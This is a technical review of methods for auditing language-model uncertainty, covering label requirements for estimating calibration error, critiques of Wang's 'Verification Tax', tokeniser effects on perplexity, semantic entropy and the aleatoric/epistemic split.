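Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, derives how the error of an ECE estimate depends on the number of labelled answers m and the model's error rate ε. The derivation assumes that the gap between accuracy and confidence changes smoothly: if confidence changes by some amount, the gap changes by at most L times that amount. With B bins, the gap varies by at most L/B within a bin, which limits the error from cancellation. The noise is at most about √(εB/m). More bins reduce the first error and increase the second, and the two are equal when

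$$B=\left(\frac{L^2m}{\varepsilon}\right)^{1/3}\qquad\text{which gives an error of order}\qquad \left(\frac{L\varepsilon}{m}\right)^{1/3}$$

Halving the error therefore takes eight times as many labels. Wang calls this quantity a floor and calculates it, with L and all constants set to 1, for several benchmarks, including MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) and GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions).

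| | MMLU | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled answers | 14,042 | 198 |
| Assumed error rate | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| Best number of bins | 45 | 7 |
| Error with a random sample, (ε/m)^(1/3) | 0.022 | 0.136 |
| Error if the auditor chooses confidence levels, √(ε/m) | 0.003 | 0.050 |

These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates because the theory does not fix the constants. L is also hard to measure. Wang reports an L of 2.45 for Qwen3-Next-80B on MMLU in one table and 5.00 in another. However, the floor scales with the cube root of L, so doubling L raises the floor by only 26%.

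The floor is also a worst case, which arises when the gap between a model's confidence and accuracy changes sign many times as confidence rises. If a model is overconfident at every level, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, and folding hardly matters. In Wang's tests on MMLU, Llama-3.1-405B had an average confidence of 0.96 and an accuracy of 0.84, a difference of 0.12, and its ECE was 0.118. The 95% interval for that ECE ran from 0.113 to 0.124, much narrower than the model's floor of 0.025. In the study of open conjectures, 87 answers were enough to establish gross overconfidence because the gap was 0.51, with a standard error of about 0.03.

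The floor is also somewhat less certain than Wang presents it. Wang's paper conjectures that no estimator can improve on this rate, even by a logarithmic factor. *On Estimation of $L_r$-Norms in Gaussian White Noise Models* (Han, Jiao and Mukherjee, 2017) studies a closely related problem, estimating the average absolute height of a curve from noisy observations. Its estimator replaces the absolute value near zero with a polynomial, which avoids much of the folding bias. For curves of this smoothness, the error is of order (n ln n)^(−1/3), where n corresponds to m/ε. At MMLU's size, that would be about half the floor if the unknown constants were the same. One of the shorter proofs in Wang's appendix also fails to establish the rate, because all the models it compares have the same ECE.

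Wang applies the floor to a well-known result from Guo and colleagues, who reported an ECE of 0.012 on the CIFAR-100 images after temperature scaling, and concludes that the result is below the noise. On 10,000 images with 15 equally full bins, a perfectly calibrated model with confidences near 0.8 would also score about 0.012. The result is therefore compatible with perfect calibration, and it cannot show whether the remaining error is 0.012 or, say, 0.005.

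### Why better models can be harder to audit

The floor is proportional to the cube root of the model's error rate, so cutting the error rate to an eighth, from 16% to 2%, only halves the floor. An auditor therefore needs fewer labels to reach the same absolute precision for a better model.

Wang's summary, "better models are harder to audit", is true only if the allowed uncertainty has to shrink along with the error rate. An uncertainty of 0.05 in the calibration error may be acceptable for a model that is wrong 20% of the time, but it is not very informative for one that is wrong 2% of the time. Estimating the calibration error to within δ requires about Lε/δ³ labels, where ε is the error rate. If δ has to be half the error rate, this becomes 8L/ε². With L = 1, that is 200 labels at an error rate of 20%, 3,200 at 5% and 80,000 at 1%.

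Below a certain sample size, an auditor also learns almost nothing. If a model is wrong once in 1,000 answers, 500 labelled answers will contain no errors about 61% of the time. Without any errors in the sample, the auditor cannot tell whether a stated confidence of 0.999 is right or slightly too high. Wang places this threshold where mε, the expected number of errors in the sample, is about 1.

### Accuracy gains compared with a calibration floor

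Wang also argues that many published benchmark gains are noise, but part of this argument wrongly applies the calibration floor to accuracy, which is a simple proportion with much smaller sampling error than ECE. Wang compares accuracy gaps between three models on the 57 MMLU subjects with this floor and concludes that 77% of the comparisons are noise.

Those subject floors contain a second mistake. The paper lists a floor of 0.175 for Professional Law, which has 1,534 questions. That is the floor for 57 answers, so the calculation appears to have used the number of subjects instead of the number of questions. The correct calibration floor would be 0.058. For accuracy, the paper's formula, 2√(ε(1−ε)/n), gives a floor of 0.024, which rises to 0.033 after allowing for independent noise in both models. The largest gap between the models was 0.040, which is above that threshold.

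A similar problem affects the claim that typical improvements on seven of eleven benchmarks fall below the floor. The list includes HumanEval and SWE-bench Verified, which are usually scored by the share of programming tasks solved. Wang does use the accuracy formula in another comparison, of 64 pairs of published scores, where 23% of the differences were too small or too close to the threshold to confirm.

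### Choosing which answers to label

Labels are often the expensive part of an audit, so an auditor can first collect confidences for a large set of unlabelled questions and then choose which answers to have labelled. To estimate the overall ECE, the auditor weights the calibration error at each confidence level by how often the model reports that level.

Wang proposes doing this in two stages. The auditor uses half the labels to find out, at many confidence levels, whether the model is overconfident or underconfident, and the other half to measure the gap where its sign is clear. Once the sign is known, the auditor can average the gaps without taking absolute values, so there is no folding bias. The stated error is of order √(ε/m), which does not depend on L, and halving it takes four times as many labels instead of eight.

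In a test on MMLU data with 2,000 labels, the errors for three models were between 0.008 and 0.009, close to what the formula predicts. The proof is less convincing because it assumes that a smooth gap can stay near zero only over a narrow range of confidences. Smoothness limits how fast the gap changes, so a smooth gap can also stay near zero over a wide range. For example, a model could be slightly overconfident at every level, and the first stage might not resolve the sign anywhere. Choosing confidence levels is a promising way to save labels, but the rate is not yet guaranteed for every model.

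### Auditing without labels

Wang proves that an auditor without labels, who has only the questions, the answers, the confidences and whatever else the model can produce, cannot bound the calibration error in the worst case. Suppose a model reports a confidence of 1.0 for every answer. If all its answers are right, its ECE is 0, and if they are all wrong, its ECE is 1. The auditor sees the same output in both cases, so any label-free method returns the same number and is wrong by at least 0.5 in one of them. More samples, more computing power or access to the model's internal weights would not help.

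The theorem is correct for the worst case, but Wang draws wider conclusions from it, including that self-evaluation provides "zero information". The theorem doesn't cover a model-based grader that is given reference answers, because that grader supplies labels. It also doesn't rule out useful estimates when the auditor has additional information. For example, if earlier tests show that a grader marks at most 5% of answers wrongly, the population ECE based on its marks is within 0.05 of the true value.

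Assumptions can also reduce the number of labels an audit needs. *Recalibrating Many Questions with Few Labels* (2026) considers many questions with a few labelled forecasts each. If the questions' calibration curves have the same general shape, all the labels help to estimate that shape, and each question's own labels are needed only to estimate its smaller differences from the others. With 100 questions and 20 labels each, 2,000 labels would help to estimate the shared shape. Wang shows that if one temperature setting describes all of a model's miscalibration, the error shrinks as 1/√m.

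By sampling a model's answers repeatedly, an auditor can sometimes prove without any labels that the model is miscalibrated, but cannot prove that it is calibrated. If a model answers every question twice, gives two incompatible answers, and reports 0.9 confidence in both, at most one answer in each pair can be right. Its accuracy at that confidence is therefore at most 0.5, and its ECE is at least 0.4.

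The experiments also do not establish that confidence carries no information about the calibration gap. Wang grouped each model's answers into bins and tested whether confidence was correlated with the size of the gap. Eight of the ten correlations in the detailed table are not statistically significant, but that can mean there were too few bins. Three of the ten entries are a correlation of −0.50 with a p-value of 0.67, which is the p-value three bins would give for that correlation, and three points can rarely show a significant relationship. One of the two significant correlations comes from a run in which a model got all 701 questions wrong on WinoGrande, a test with two options per question. Random guessing would get about half right, so a fault in reading the answers is more likely than a real error rate of 100%.

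### Upper bounds with a guarantee

A buyer or regulator may care less about the best estimate of calibration error than about a limit that the true error is very unlikely to exceed. Setting such a limit requires an assumption about the calibration curve, which gives the true accuracy at each confidence. *T-Cal* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proved that assuming the curve is continuous is not enough, because a continuous curve could swing above and below the diagonal so quickly that no finite sample would reveal the swings.

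*Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2025) offers two ways around this. The first assumes a limit on how much the curve rises and falls in total. If accuracy never falls as confidence rises, that total is at most 1. The second needs no assumption about the original model, because it adds a small random amount to every confidence before use. This noise smooths the curve, as it does in the logit-smoothed ECE of Chidambaram and colleagues, and the amount of noise determines how steep the curve can be. In both methods, the auditor estimates the curve on one part of the data, measures the average gap on another, and adds allowances for sampling noise and for errors in the estimated curve.

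Adding noise with a scale of 1/64 to the confidences hardly changed AUROC in three tests, on film reviews, spam and images. However, the bound on calibration error applies to the noisy confidences, so a provider that relies on it has to use those in its product. Ciosek and colleagues also needed about ten million labelled examples to get a bound within 0.01 to 0.02 of the true error. They compared it with ordinary binned ECE on four artificial calibration curves. Binned ECE did very well on three, but on the fourth its error stayed large however much data they added. An auditor of a real model would not know which case applied.

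A language model's calibration is easier to audit when the model states its confidence in round numbers. If it uses only eleven values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, the auditor can estimate the accuracy at each value directly, without assumptions about the values in between.

### Confidence intervals and tests

For most audits ten million labels are out of reach, and a confidence interval is a more realistic aim. Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2024), in *A Confidence Interval for the $\ell_2$ Expected Calibration Error*, construct one for the squared version of ECE. They begin by removing the bias. Write $u_i = y_i - c_i$ for the outcome minus the confidence of answer i. Squaring a bin's average gap includes the square of every $u_i$, which is positive even for a calibrated model. Their estimator keeps only the products of different answers in the same bin:

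$$T=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{b}\frac{1}{n_b-1}\sum_{i\ne j\ \text{in}\ b}u_i\,u_j$$

If a model is calibrated, these products average to zero. For the ten answers at 0.9 and 0.6 confidence in the earlier example, the ordinary squared error is 0.005, while T is −0.045. A negative value means the sample contains no evidence of miscalibration.

The width of the interval is harder to get right because, with a fixed set of bins, the random variation in T shrinks in proportion to 1/n for a calibrated model and 1/√n for a miscalibrated one. Sun and colleagues account for this difference and include zero in the interval when T is small enough. Many published error bars on ECE come from the bootstrap, which recomputes a metric on random redraws of the same answers. Sun and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals miss the true value too often, especially for models close to calibration.

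If the interval includes zero, a provider can say that the test data do not distinguish its model from a calibrated one. This is easy to do with a small test, so the upper end of the interval is more informative. If the interval for the squared error runs from 0 to 0.01, the root-mean-square gap could be as large as 0.1. The ordinary ECE is never larger than the root-mean-square gap, so the same limit applies to it.

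A hypothesis test checks only whether a perfectly calibrated model could plausibly produce the observed result. The test by Lee and colleagues computes a bias-corrected calibration error for several numbers of bins, compares each error with its distribution under perfect calibration, and reports miscalibration if any is too large. Varying the number of bins means the test can detect both broad and narrow gaps, while a fixed 15 bins may miss one kind. Lee and colleagues recommend such tests before claiming that a method has improved calibration, because a lower ECE on a finite test set may be due to chance.

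A test that finds no calibration error is weak evidence of good calibration if the sample is small. In simulations with a false-alarm rate of 5%, Roelofs and colleagues needed more than 10,000 answers to detect a calibration error of 0.02. With fewer than 500, they could reliably detect only errors above 0.10.

### Subgroups and multi-step systems

A model can be well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated for one group of users, so an auditor may want a separate figure for each group. But folding bias makes small groups look worse calibrated than large ones. If a model is perfectly calibrated for everyone, with confidences near 0.8 and ten equally full bins, the expected ECE is 0.014 for a group with 5,000 answers and 0.064 for a group with 250. Sadatsafavi and colleagues warn that such differences can lead to false conclusions about fairness.

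Precise estimates for small groups also require more data. If a group supplies 5% of the answers, a random sample has to be 20 times as large as the number of answers needed from that group. Wang works through an example inspired by the EU's AI Act, with ten groups that each make up at least 5% of cases, an error rate of 5% and a precision of 0.02. Wang arrives at 1.25 million labels, more than the roughly 707,000 labelled chest X-rays in three public collections. But that total counts a separate random sample for every group, and one sample can serve them all. Each group needs 6,250 labels, so a random sample of about 125,000 is enough, or 62,500 if the auditor can select cases by group. The three X-ray collections together would be large enough if they recorded the groups.

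Training a model to be calibrated for many groups at once is a separate problem with its own data requirements. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that the number of examples needed grows with the inverse cube of the permitted error when the number of groups increases as that error shrinks, compared with the inverse square for overall calibration.

For systems that work in several steps, such as an AI agent, Wang argues that the number of labels an audit needs grows exponentially with the number of steps. If each step can double the steepness of the calibration gap, ten steps can multiply it by 1,024, and the number of labels grows in proportion. In a real two-step system, the estimated steepness L was 3.05, against 1.41 for a single model. However, multiplying the steepness of the steps gives only an upper limit for the final gap, so the number of labels may not grow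 this fast. An auditor who checks only the final answer and its confidence can apply the noise method of Ciosek and colleagues, which limits the steepness however many steps came before. This includes systems with search or other tools, which Wang considers impossible to verify from end to end.

### A sample-size calculation

Suppose a provider reports an ECE of 0.02 for a model that is wrong 10% of the time, and an auditor wants to confirm that the true value is at most 0.05. The auditor's estimate must be accurate to within 0.03. With L = 1, the formula Lε/δ³ gives 0.1/0.03³, or about 3,700 labelled answers. With L = 2, it gives about 7,400. Again with L = 1, checking the same claim for a group that supplies 5% of the answers takes about 3,700 labels from that group, or a random sample of about 74,000 answers. Measuring the ECE to within 0.01 would take 100,000 labels.

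For confidences near 0.9, the table compares this floor with two simpler quantities. One is the ECE a perfectly calibrated model would get by chance with ten equally full bins. The other is the 95% margin of error for average confidence minus accuracy, a difference that can reveal general overconfidence but not errors that cancel out.

| Labelled answers | Chance ECE of a calibrated model | Margin for average confidence minus accuracy | Floor for ECE, L = 1 |
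|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.054 | 0.042 | 0.079 |
| 1,000 | 0.024 | 0.019 | 0.046 |
| 10,000 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.022 |
| 100,000 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.010 |

With 1,000 labels, the auditor would probably notice if the model were overconfident by 0.05 on average, but could not confirm the reported 0.02, because even a perfectly calibrated model would typically score 0.024.

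## Uncertainty measures computed from a model's own output distribution

Auditors can estimate calibration error by comparing a model's confidences with whether its answers were right, and more labelled answers make the estimate more precise. They cannot check entropy and several related measures this way, because nobody observes the true uncertainty of a question. Evaluators compute these measures from a model's probabilities or sampled answers, and the results also depend on a tokeniser, a second model that groups answers, or the make-up of an ensemble.

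### Perplexity and the tokeniser

*Perplexity* summarises how well a model predicts a given text. For a text of N tokens it is

$$\text{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(t_i\mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\right)$$

A text's total negative log-likelihood is minus the sum of the log-probabilities the model assigns to its N tokens. It is measured in nats, or in bits if the logarithm has base 2. Dividing this total by N and undoing the logarithm gives the perplexity. A model that always spreads its probability evenly over 50 tokens has a perplexity of 50. The *tokeniser*, the program that cuts text into tokens, determines N.

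Suppose two models each give a 100-character text a total negative log-likelihood of 20 nats. If the first model's tokeniser splits the text into 20 tokens, its perplexity is e¹, or 2.72. If the second model's tokeniser splits it into 25 tokens, its perplexity is e^0.8, or 2.23. The second model looks better, although both assign the text the same probability. Dividing by characters instead of tokens gives both models 0.2 nats per character.

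Many papers therefore divide by the length of the text in bytes, the units in which computers store it. A letter of plain English takes one byte. *Byte Language Models* (2026) converts the average loss per token, in nats, like this:

$$\text{bits per byte}=\frac{\text{tokens}}{\text{bytes}}\times\frac{\text{loss per token}}{\ln 2}$$

Both models in the example get 0.29. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) recommends this measure, or perplexity per byte or per word, because these measures do not depend on the tokeniser.

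*Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) shows that bits per byte is not fully independent of the tokeniser. The paper scores untrained models that give every token in a vocabulary of V tokens the same probability, and so use log₂V bits per token. A larger vocabulary means more bits per token but fewer tokens per byte, and the two effects do not cancel. On English web text, the untrained model scored best with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens. The best size was 504 for Hindi and 117,000 for Russian. Two published tokenisers, both with 200,000 tokens, differed by 0.88 bits per byte before any training. The scores depend on the tokeniser because developers fit tokenisers to real text, so common strings become single tokens and even a uniform model gives them relatively high probability. An auditor can calculate this advantage from the tokeniser alone.

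Schaeffer and Koyejo also prove that any metric that avoids this problem must have another flaw. No metric can have all three of these properties: only the true distribution gets the best score, models that assign every text the same probability get equal scores, and all untrained models tie. Bits per byte lacks the third. It correctly measures how compactly a tokeniser and a model together encode a text, but not how much the model has learned.

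A lower bits-per-byte figure also does not reliably mean better answers. Schaeffer and Koyejo examined one network design trained with 85 tokenisers on the same documents. Across four benchmarks, the correlation between bits per byte and the task score ranged from −0.30 to +0.02, whereas a useful measure would have a strongly negative correlation. On multiple-choice questions, part of the correct answer's negative log-probability reflects how unlikely the model is to produce any of the listed options. In 49 released models, most of the difference between tokenisers lay in that part, which does not affect which option the model picks.

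Bits per byte is also hard to compare between languages, because some scripts need more bytes per character. Khmer typically takes three. If a model assigns a sentence the same probability in Khmer and English, dividing by more bytes gives Khmer a lower, and therefore better, score. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) compared 50 small models trained on parallel texts in ten languages, with five vocabulary sizes per language. The rank correlation between bits per byte and the number of bytes was −0.94, and between perplexity and the number of tokens it was −0.93. The paper recommends comparing the total negative log-likelihood of translated sentences, without dividing by bytes or tokens. That total had no significant correlation with length, though ten languages are too few to rule out a moderate one.

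### Entropy over wordings and over meanings

Perplexity needs a text to score. *Predictive entropy* instead describes how varied a model's own answers to a question x are:

$$H(x)=-\sum_{y}p(y\mid x)\ln p(y\mid x)$$

Predictive entropy, −Σ p(y | x) ln p(y | x), sums over every possible answer y to a prompt x. Evaluators cannot list every answer, so they sample answers from the model and average −ln p(y | x). If a model asked for the capital of France alternates between "Paris" and "It's Paris", the variation in wording raises the entropy even though both answers mean the same thing.

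*Semantic entropy* removes this effect by grouping answers with the same meaning before computing the entropy. If $p_c$ is the share of samples in group c, the semantic entropy is −Σ $p_c$ ln $p_c$. Ten samples in groups of six, three and one have an entropy of 0.90 nats. If the grouping model merges the first two groups, the entropy falls to 0.33 nats, although the tested model's answers are unchanged.

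The grouping model is usually a small language model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) groups two answers together if the model gives a probability above 0.5 that each implies the other. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) compares each new answer with one representative of each existing group, so the order of the answers can affect the grouping. Some of its experiments also limit the grouping model's input to 100 tokens per pair, which can cut off the end of long answers.

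*Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) used Claude 4.5 to check the groups, and people then reviewed its judgements. The grouping was 94% accurate on short answers. Most of the errors put refusals with the same meaning into separate groups. If a model declined to answer ten times in ten different wordings and each refusal was put in its own group, the entropy would be 2.30 nats instead of zero.

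Other methods replace this model but still need settings. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) groups answers by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent their meaning. For every pair of model and dataset, it tries 450 combinations of two thresholds and keeps the one with the highest AUROC. This tuning needs labelled answers, and different models' answers are grouped by different rules before their entropies are computed. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* pools the answers of all its models and groups them once, so the same rule applies to every model.

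Evaluators typically draw five or ten answers to estimate entropy, according to *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026). Small samples miss rare meanings, so they underestimate the entropy on average, as *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) found by comparing samples of 5 to 100 answers. If a model's answers have two equally likely meanings, the true entropy is 0.69 nats, but the expected estimate is 0.58 from five answers and 0.64 from ten.

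*Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* divides the entropy by ln k, its largest possible value with k samples, so that results from different sample counts can be compared. This can overcorrect. When a model is equally likely to give either of two meanings, the expected normalized entropy is 0.36 with five samples and 0.15 with 100.

*Temperature* is a setting that controls how varied sampling is. Halving it from 1 to 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. For two one-token answers with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, this gives 0.84 and 0.16, and the entropy falls from 0.61 to 0.43. *HACK* (2025) found a change in the same direction with Mistral models. Even more of their false answers counted as certain under semantic entropy at a temperature of 0.5 than at 1.

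Some versions of semantic entropy weight each answer by its probability instead of counting samples, and the weights depend on whether that probability is normalised for length. For example, a one-token answer might have probability 0.4, while a five-token answer with a different meaning has a probability of 0.8 for each token. The longer answer's total probability is 0.33, so the short one gets 55% of the combined weight. After length normalisation, the weights are 0.4 and 0.8, and the longer answer gets 67%.

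Length normalisation affects how well semantic entropy finds errors. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared 14 methods on question-answering datasets. Semantic entropy was among the best three in 56% of cases with length normalisation and in 13% without it.

### Chance, ignorance and the ensemble

High entropy alone does not show whether a model's uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from chance in the outcome, as with a fair coin, while *epistemic* uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. The difference matters to developers because collecting more data can reduce only epistemic uncertainty.

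The usual way to separate them needs an *ensemble*, a set of M models trained separately or M random variants of one model. If member m gives the probabilities $p_m$ and $\bar p$ is their average, then

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}H(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{I}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The last term, *mutual information*, measures how much the members disagree. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes the formula as standard for choosing training data, for selective prediction and for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

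Suppose two members of an ensemble give "yes" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Their average is 0.5, which has an entropy of 0.693 nats, while each member's own entropy is 0.325 nats. The mutual information is the difference, 0.368 nats. If the second member were a copy of the first, the mutual information would be zero, regardless of any gaps in what both had learned.

A small ensemble also makes some splits of total uncertainty impossible, as Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) show in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*. For a yes/no question with an average probability of 0.95, the total uncertainty is 0.20 nats. With two members, at most 0.04 nats of this can be attributed to lack of knowledge, which happens when one gives a probability of 1 and the other gives 0.9. With ten members, the limit is 0.13 nats. They proved the general shape of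 this boundary for two classes. For more classes, it remains a conjecture that their simulations support.

In experiments with image classifiers of 4 to 41 million parameters, larger networks were more accurate, but the epistemic share of their uncertainty fell to about 20%. Adding ensemble members raised that share. A provider's choice of a large model and a small ensemble could therefore lead it to report that little of the model's uncertainty comes from ignorance.

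### Is the split well defined?

Critics argue that the definition of epistemic uncertainty is a more basic problem than ensemble size. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) considers a belief split evenly between two extremes, such as knowing that a trick coin always lands the same way but not which way. If epistemic uncertainty means disagreement between the remaining possibilities, it is at its maximum here. Under another definition, it shrinks as possibilities are ruled out, so it is close to zero because only two are left.

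Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, found that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" each for several different quantities. Mutual information is meant to measure how much uncertainty unlimited data would remove. They argue that it only estimates this, sometimes very badly, because it relies on the model's current beliefs. It can still help in choosing the next training examples, since it approximates how much one more observation would reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters.

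*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) separates ignorance that more of the same data would remove from ignorance that only a different kind of data would remove. If two theories agree on every case like those in the training set but disagree about a new one, no amount of similar data will show which is right. The resulting uncertainty is epistemic when measured by mutual information, but not under the textbook definition of epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty that vanishes with more data.

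The epistemic share of uncertainty depends on the formula, even in simple cases. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) replaces entropy with variance, partly because mutual information does not peak under complete ignorance. For the members at 0.9 and 0.1, the total variance of 0.25 splits into 0.09 aleatoric and 0.16 epistemic, so the epistemic share is 64%, compared with 53% under the entropy formula.

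Defenders of the distinction, such as Sale and colleagues, reply that the alleged failures are "better understood as flaws of particular mathematical frameworks" (quoted in Alamri, Caprio and Brown's *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, 2026). *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) accepts that mutual information has drawbacks but uses it because it works in practice, including for detecting errors and unfamiliar inputs. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) takes the middle position that the distinction has a clear meaning only within a stated model. For example, a coin toss is chance to an ordinary observer but would be predictable to someone who knew the coin's exact physical state.

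Alamri and colleagues derive the measures from two choices, a model and a proper scoring rule. Their calculation gives the average entropy of the ensemble members, the disagreement between them, and a third term for the gap between the model and reality. The first two can be computed from the model's predictions alone, but the third requires knowing the truth. Mistakes shared by identical copies would appear in this third term.

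*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) shows that a model's aleatoric estimate is correct on average if its whole spread of predictions matches the real spread of probabilities among the cases it treats alike. This makes the defenders' position testable in principle, but a direct test needs repeated outcomes for each question, such as several doctors' independent readings of the same scan, because a single outcome cannot show how much chance was involved.

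### Calibration computed from grouped samples

Grouped samples can also provide a confidence signal that an auditor can check. The evaluator groups the answers by meaning and uses self-consistency instead of entropy. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting calibration error *Sem-ECE*.

The evaluation used 50 answers per question from five commercial models, grouped by meaning using GPT-5.4. The simpler version of Sem-ECE uses the same samples to pick the most common answer and to measure its share. This overstates confidence, because which answer is most common depends partly on chance. If two answers are equally likely, the share of the more common one averages 0.62 in ten samples and 0.56 in 50, instead of 0.5. The held-out version picks the answer from 25 samples and measures its share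 in the other 25, averaged over ten random splits. It understates confidence on close questions, though by less, because the most common answer in the first 25 samples is sometimes not the model's most likely one.

The table gives their results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, alongside the calibration error of verbalised confidence.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE, verbalised | ECE, same samples | ECE, held-out samples |
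|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.336 | 0.515 | 0.198 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.482 | 0.203 | 0.353 | 0.345 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.609 | 0.377 | 0.181 | 0.172 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.229 | 0.606 | 0.365 | 0.349 |
| Mistral Large | 0.260 | 0.602 | 0.522 | 0.512 |

The held-out version had the lowest calibration error of the three in 12 of 15 combinations of model and benchmark. A lower calibration error does not make a method a better audit tool, although Wang and colleagues present it as an advantage. Under their own theory, the held-out figure for some questions is lower than the other version's but further from the value that unlimited samples would give. The two versions also differ by at most 0.02, far less than either usually differs from the verbalised figure.

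Two features of the design limit comparisons between models. GPT-5.4 grouped the answers and was also one of the models tested. The question sets also differed between models. On PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things, the Claude result covers 499 questions, while the others cover about 1,900 to 2,000.

A model's samples can agree on a wrong answer. On SimpleQA, the most common answer from Claude Opus 4.6 had an average share of 0.835 of the samples but was right only 48.2% of the time. The difference between average share and accuracy equals the same-sample ECE of 0.353, so nearly all of the calibration error is overconfidence. Semantic entropy has the same limitation, since a model that always repeats one wrong answer has an entropy of zero.

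### Base models are calibrated at the level of meaning

The overconfidence does not seem to come from the first stage of training. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* measured calibration similarly, also with 50 samples per question, in more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from two mathematics and two factual datasets. *Base models*, which have only learned to predict text, were well calibrated in nearly all the experiments where they answered in a phrase or a sentence. Small models were about as well calibrated as large ones.

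The proposed explanation is based on the training objective. Suppose a base model puts 70% of its probability on one meaning in cases where that meaning is right 60% of the time. Moving some probability away from every wording of that answer would lower its training loss, so training should remove the error if the correction is easy to learn. The correction is easy to learn only if the model can predict which meaning it will express before it starts writing. The paper proves that a model is calibrated exactly when no such correction would lower its loss. The claim that training finds these corrections rests on weaker results and on the experiments.

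The explanation suggests that calibration could fail in two situations, and the experiments found both. The first is further training with a different objective. In one family of Mistral models, the version fine-tuned on example answers stayed fairly well calibrated, but the version then trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers did not. The second is step-by-step reasoning, because the model cannot predict its conclusion in advance. Base models that reasoned through mathematics problems were underconfident, since their most common answer was almost always right but often made up only a modest share of the samples.

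The commercial models in the Sem-ECE study have all had further training, so their large errors fit this explanation, although the two studies used different models and different versions of ECE. A provider therefore cannot use a base model's calibration as evidence about the assistant built from it.

The same account describes a partial test of calibration that needs no labels. The researchers trained a small add-on to predict the distribution of a model's answers from the question alone, using five base models and three answer styles on school mathematics problems. Models tended to be well calibrated where the add-on predicted well. This result doesn't contradict Wang's proof that label-free audits fail in the worst case, because the test relies on how the model was trained, and a correlation found on one dataset may not hold on another.

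### What an auditor can test

An auditor can check whether an entropy behaves as a useful uncertainty measure should, even though there is no true value to compare it with. Ielanskyi and colleagues list three requirements: uncertainty should be higher where the model is more likely to be wrong, it should not fall when the input comes from an unfamiliar source, and it should not fall when someone has corrupted the input.

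For the first requirement, the auditor computes the AUROC of the uncertainty measure against marked answers. Errors in the marking can change which measure looks best. Answer length is a useful baseline, because a measure that cannot beat it adds little. In the study of 14 methods, answer length alone was among the best three in 31% of cases, more often than semantic entropy without length normalisation.

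Christensen and colleagues treated three classes in each image dataset as unfamiliar and checked whether uncertainty was higher on images from those classes. Aleatoric uncertainty often detected these images better than epistemic uncertainty did, the opposite of what the names suggest. An auditor rarely knows what data a commercial language model was trained on, but can reasonably use questions about events after its training cut-off as unfamiliar inputs.

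The remaining test is to change one component at a time and count how many decisions change. With a threshold of 0.5 nats, the answer would go to a person if the ten samples were grouped 6-3-1, but straight to the user if they were grouped 9-1. If the provider hands over 50 stored answers per question, the auditor can try another grouping model or smaller samples without querying the audited model again. Testing another temperature requires new samples, and testing a larger ensemble requires access to more members.

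## Experiments that change how confidence is obtained

Experimenters can also change one component at a time to study confidence signals that an auditor can compare with graded answers. They keep the model and questions fixed, vary how the confidence is obtained, and record how much each metric changes.

### The scale offered to the model

Prompts for verbalised confidence usually ask for a number from 0 to 100. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026), first released as *Rescaling Confidence*, examined how much of that range models use. It tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, two LLaMA-4 models and two Qwen3 models on MMLU exam questions, school mathematics problems and questions about common misconceptions. Each model's three most common scores accounted for between 78% (LLaMA-4-Maverick) and 92% (Gemini) of all the scores it gave. No model used more than 28 of the 101 possible scores. Gemini gave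 a score of 100 on 68% of questions and answered 79% of those correctly.

Such clumping makes binned metrics sensitive to how the bins are chosen. With ten equal-width bins, 95 and 100 share the top bin, so ECE depends mainly on the gap between average confidence and accuracy in that bin. LLaMA-4-Maverick gave 90 on 36% of questions, and 90 lies on a bin boundary, so all of those answers can fall in either of two bins, depending on the boundary rule. Bins with equal numbers of answers have to split large clumps, which arbitrarily puts answers with the same stated confidence in different bins. For GPT-5.2 on MMLU, ECE was 0.082 with ten equal-width bins, 0.102 with twenty, and 0.051 with ten equally full ones. Grouping answers by their exact stated confidence avoids having to choose bins.

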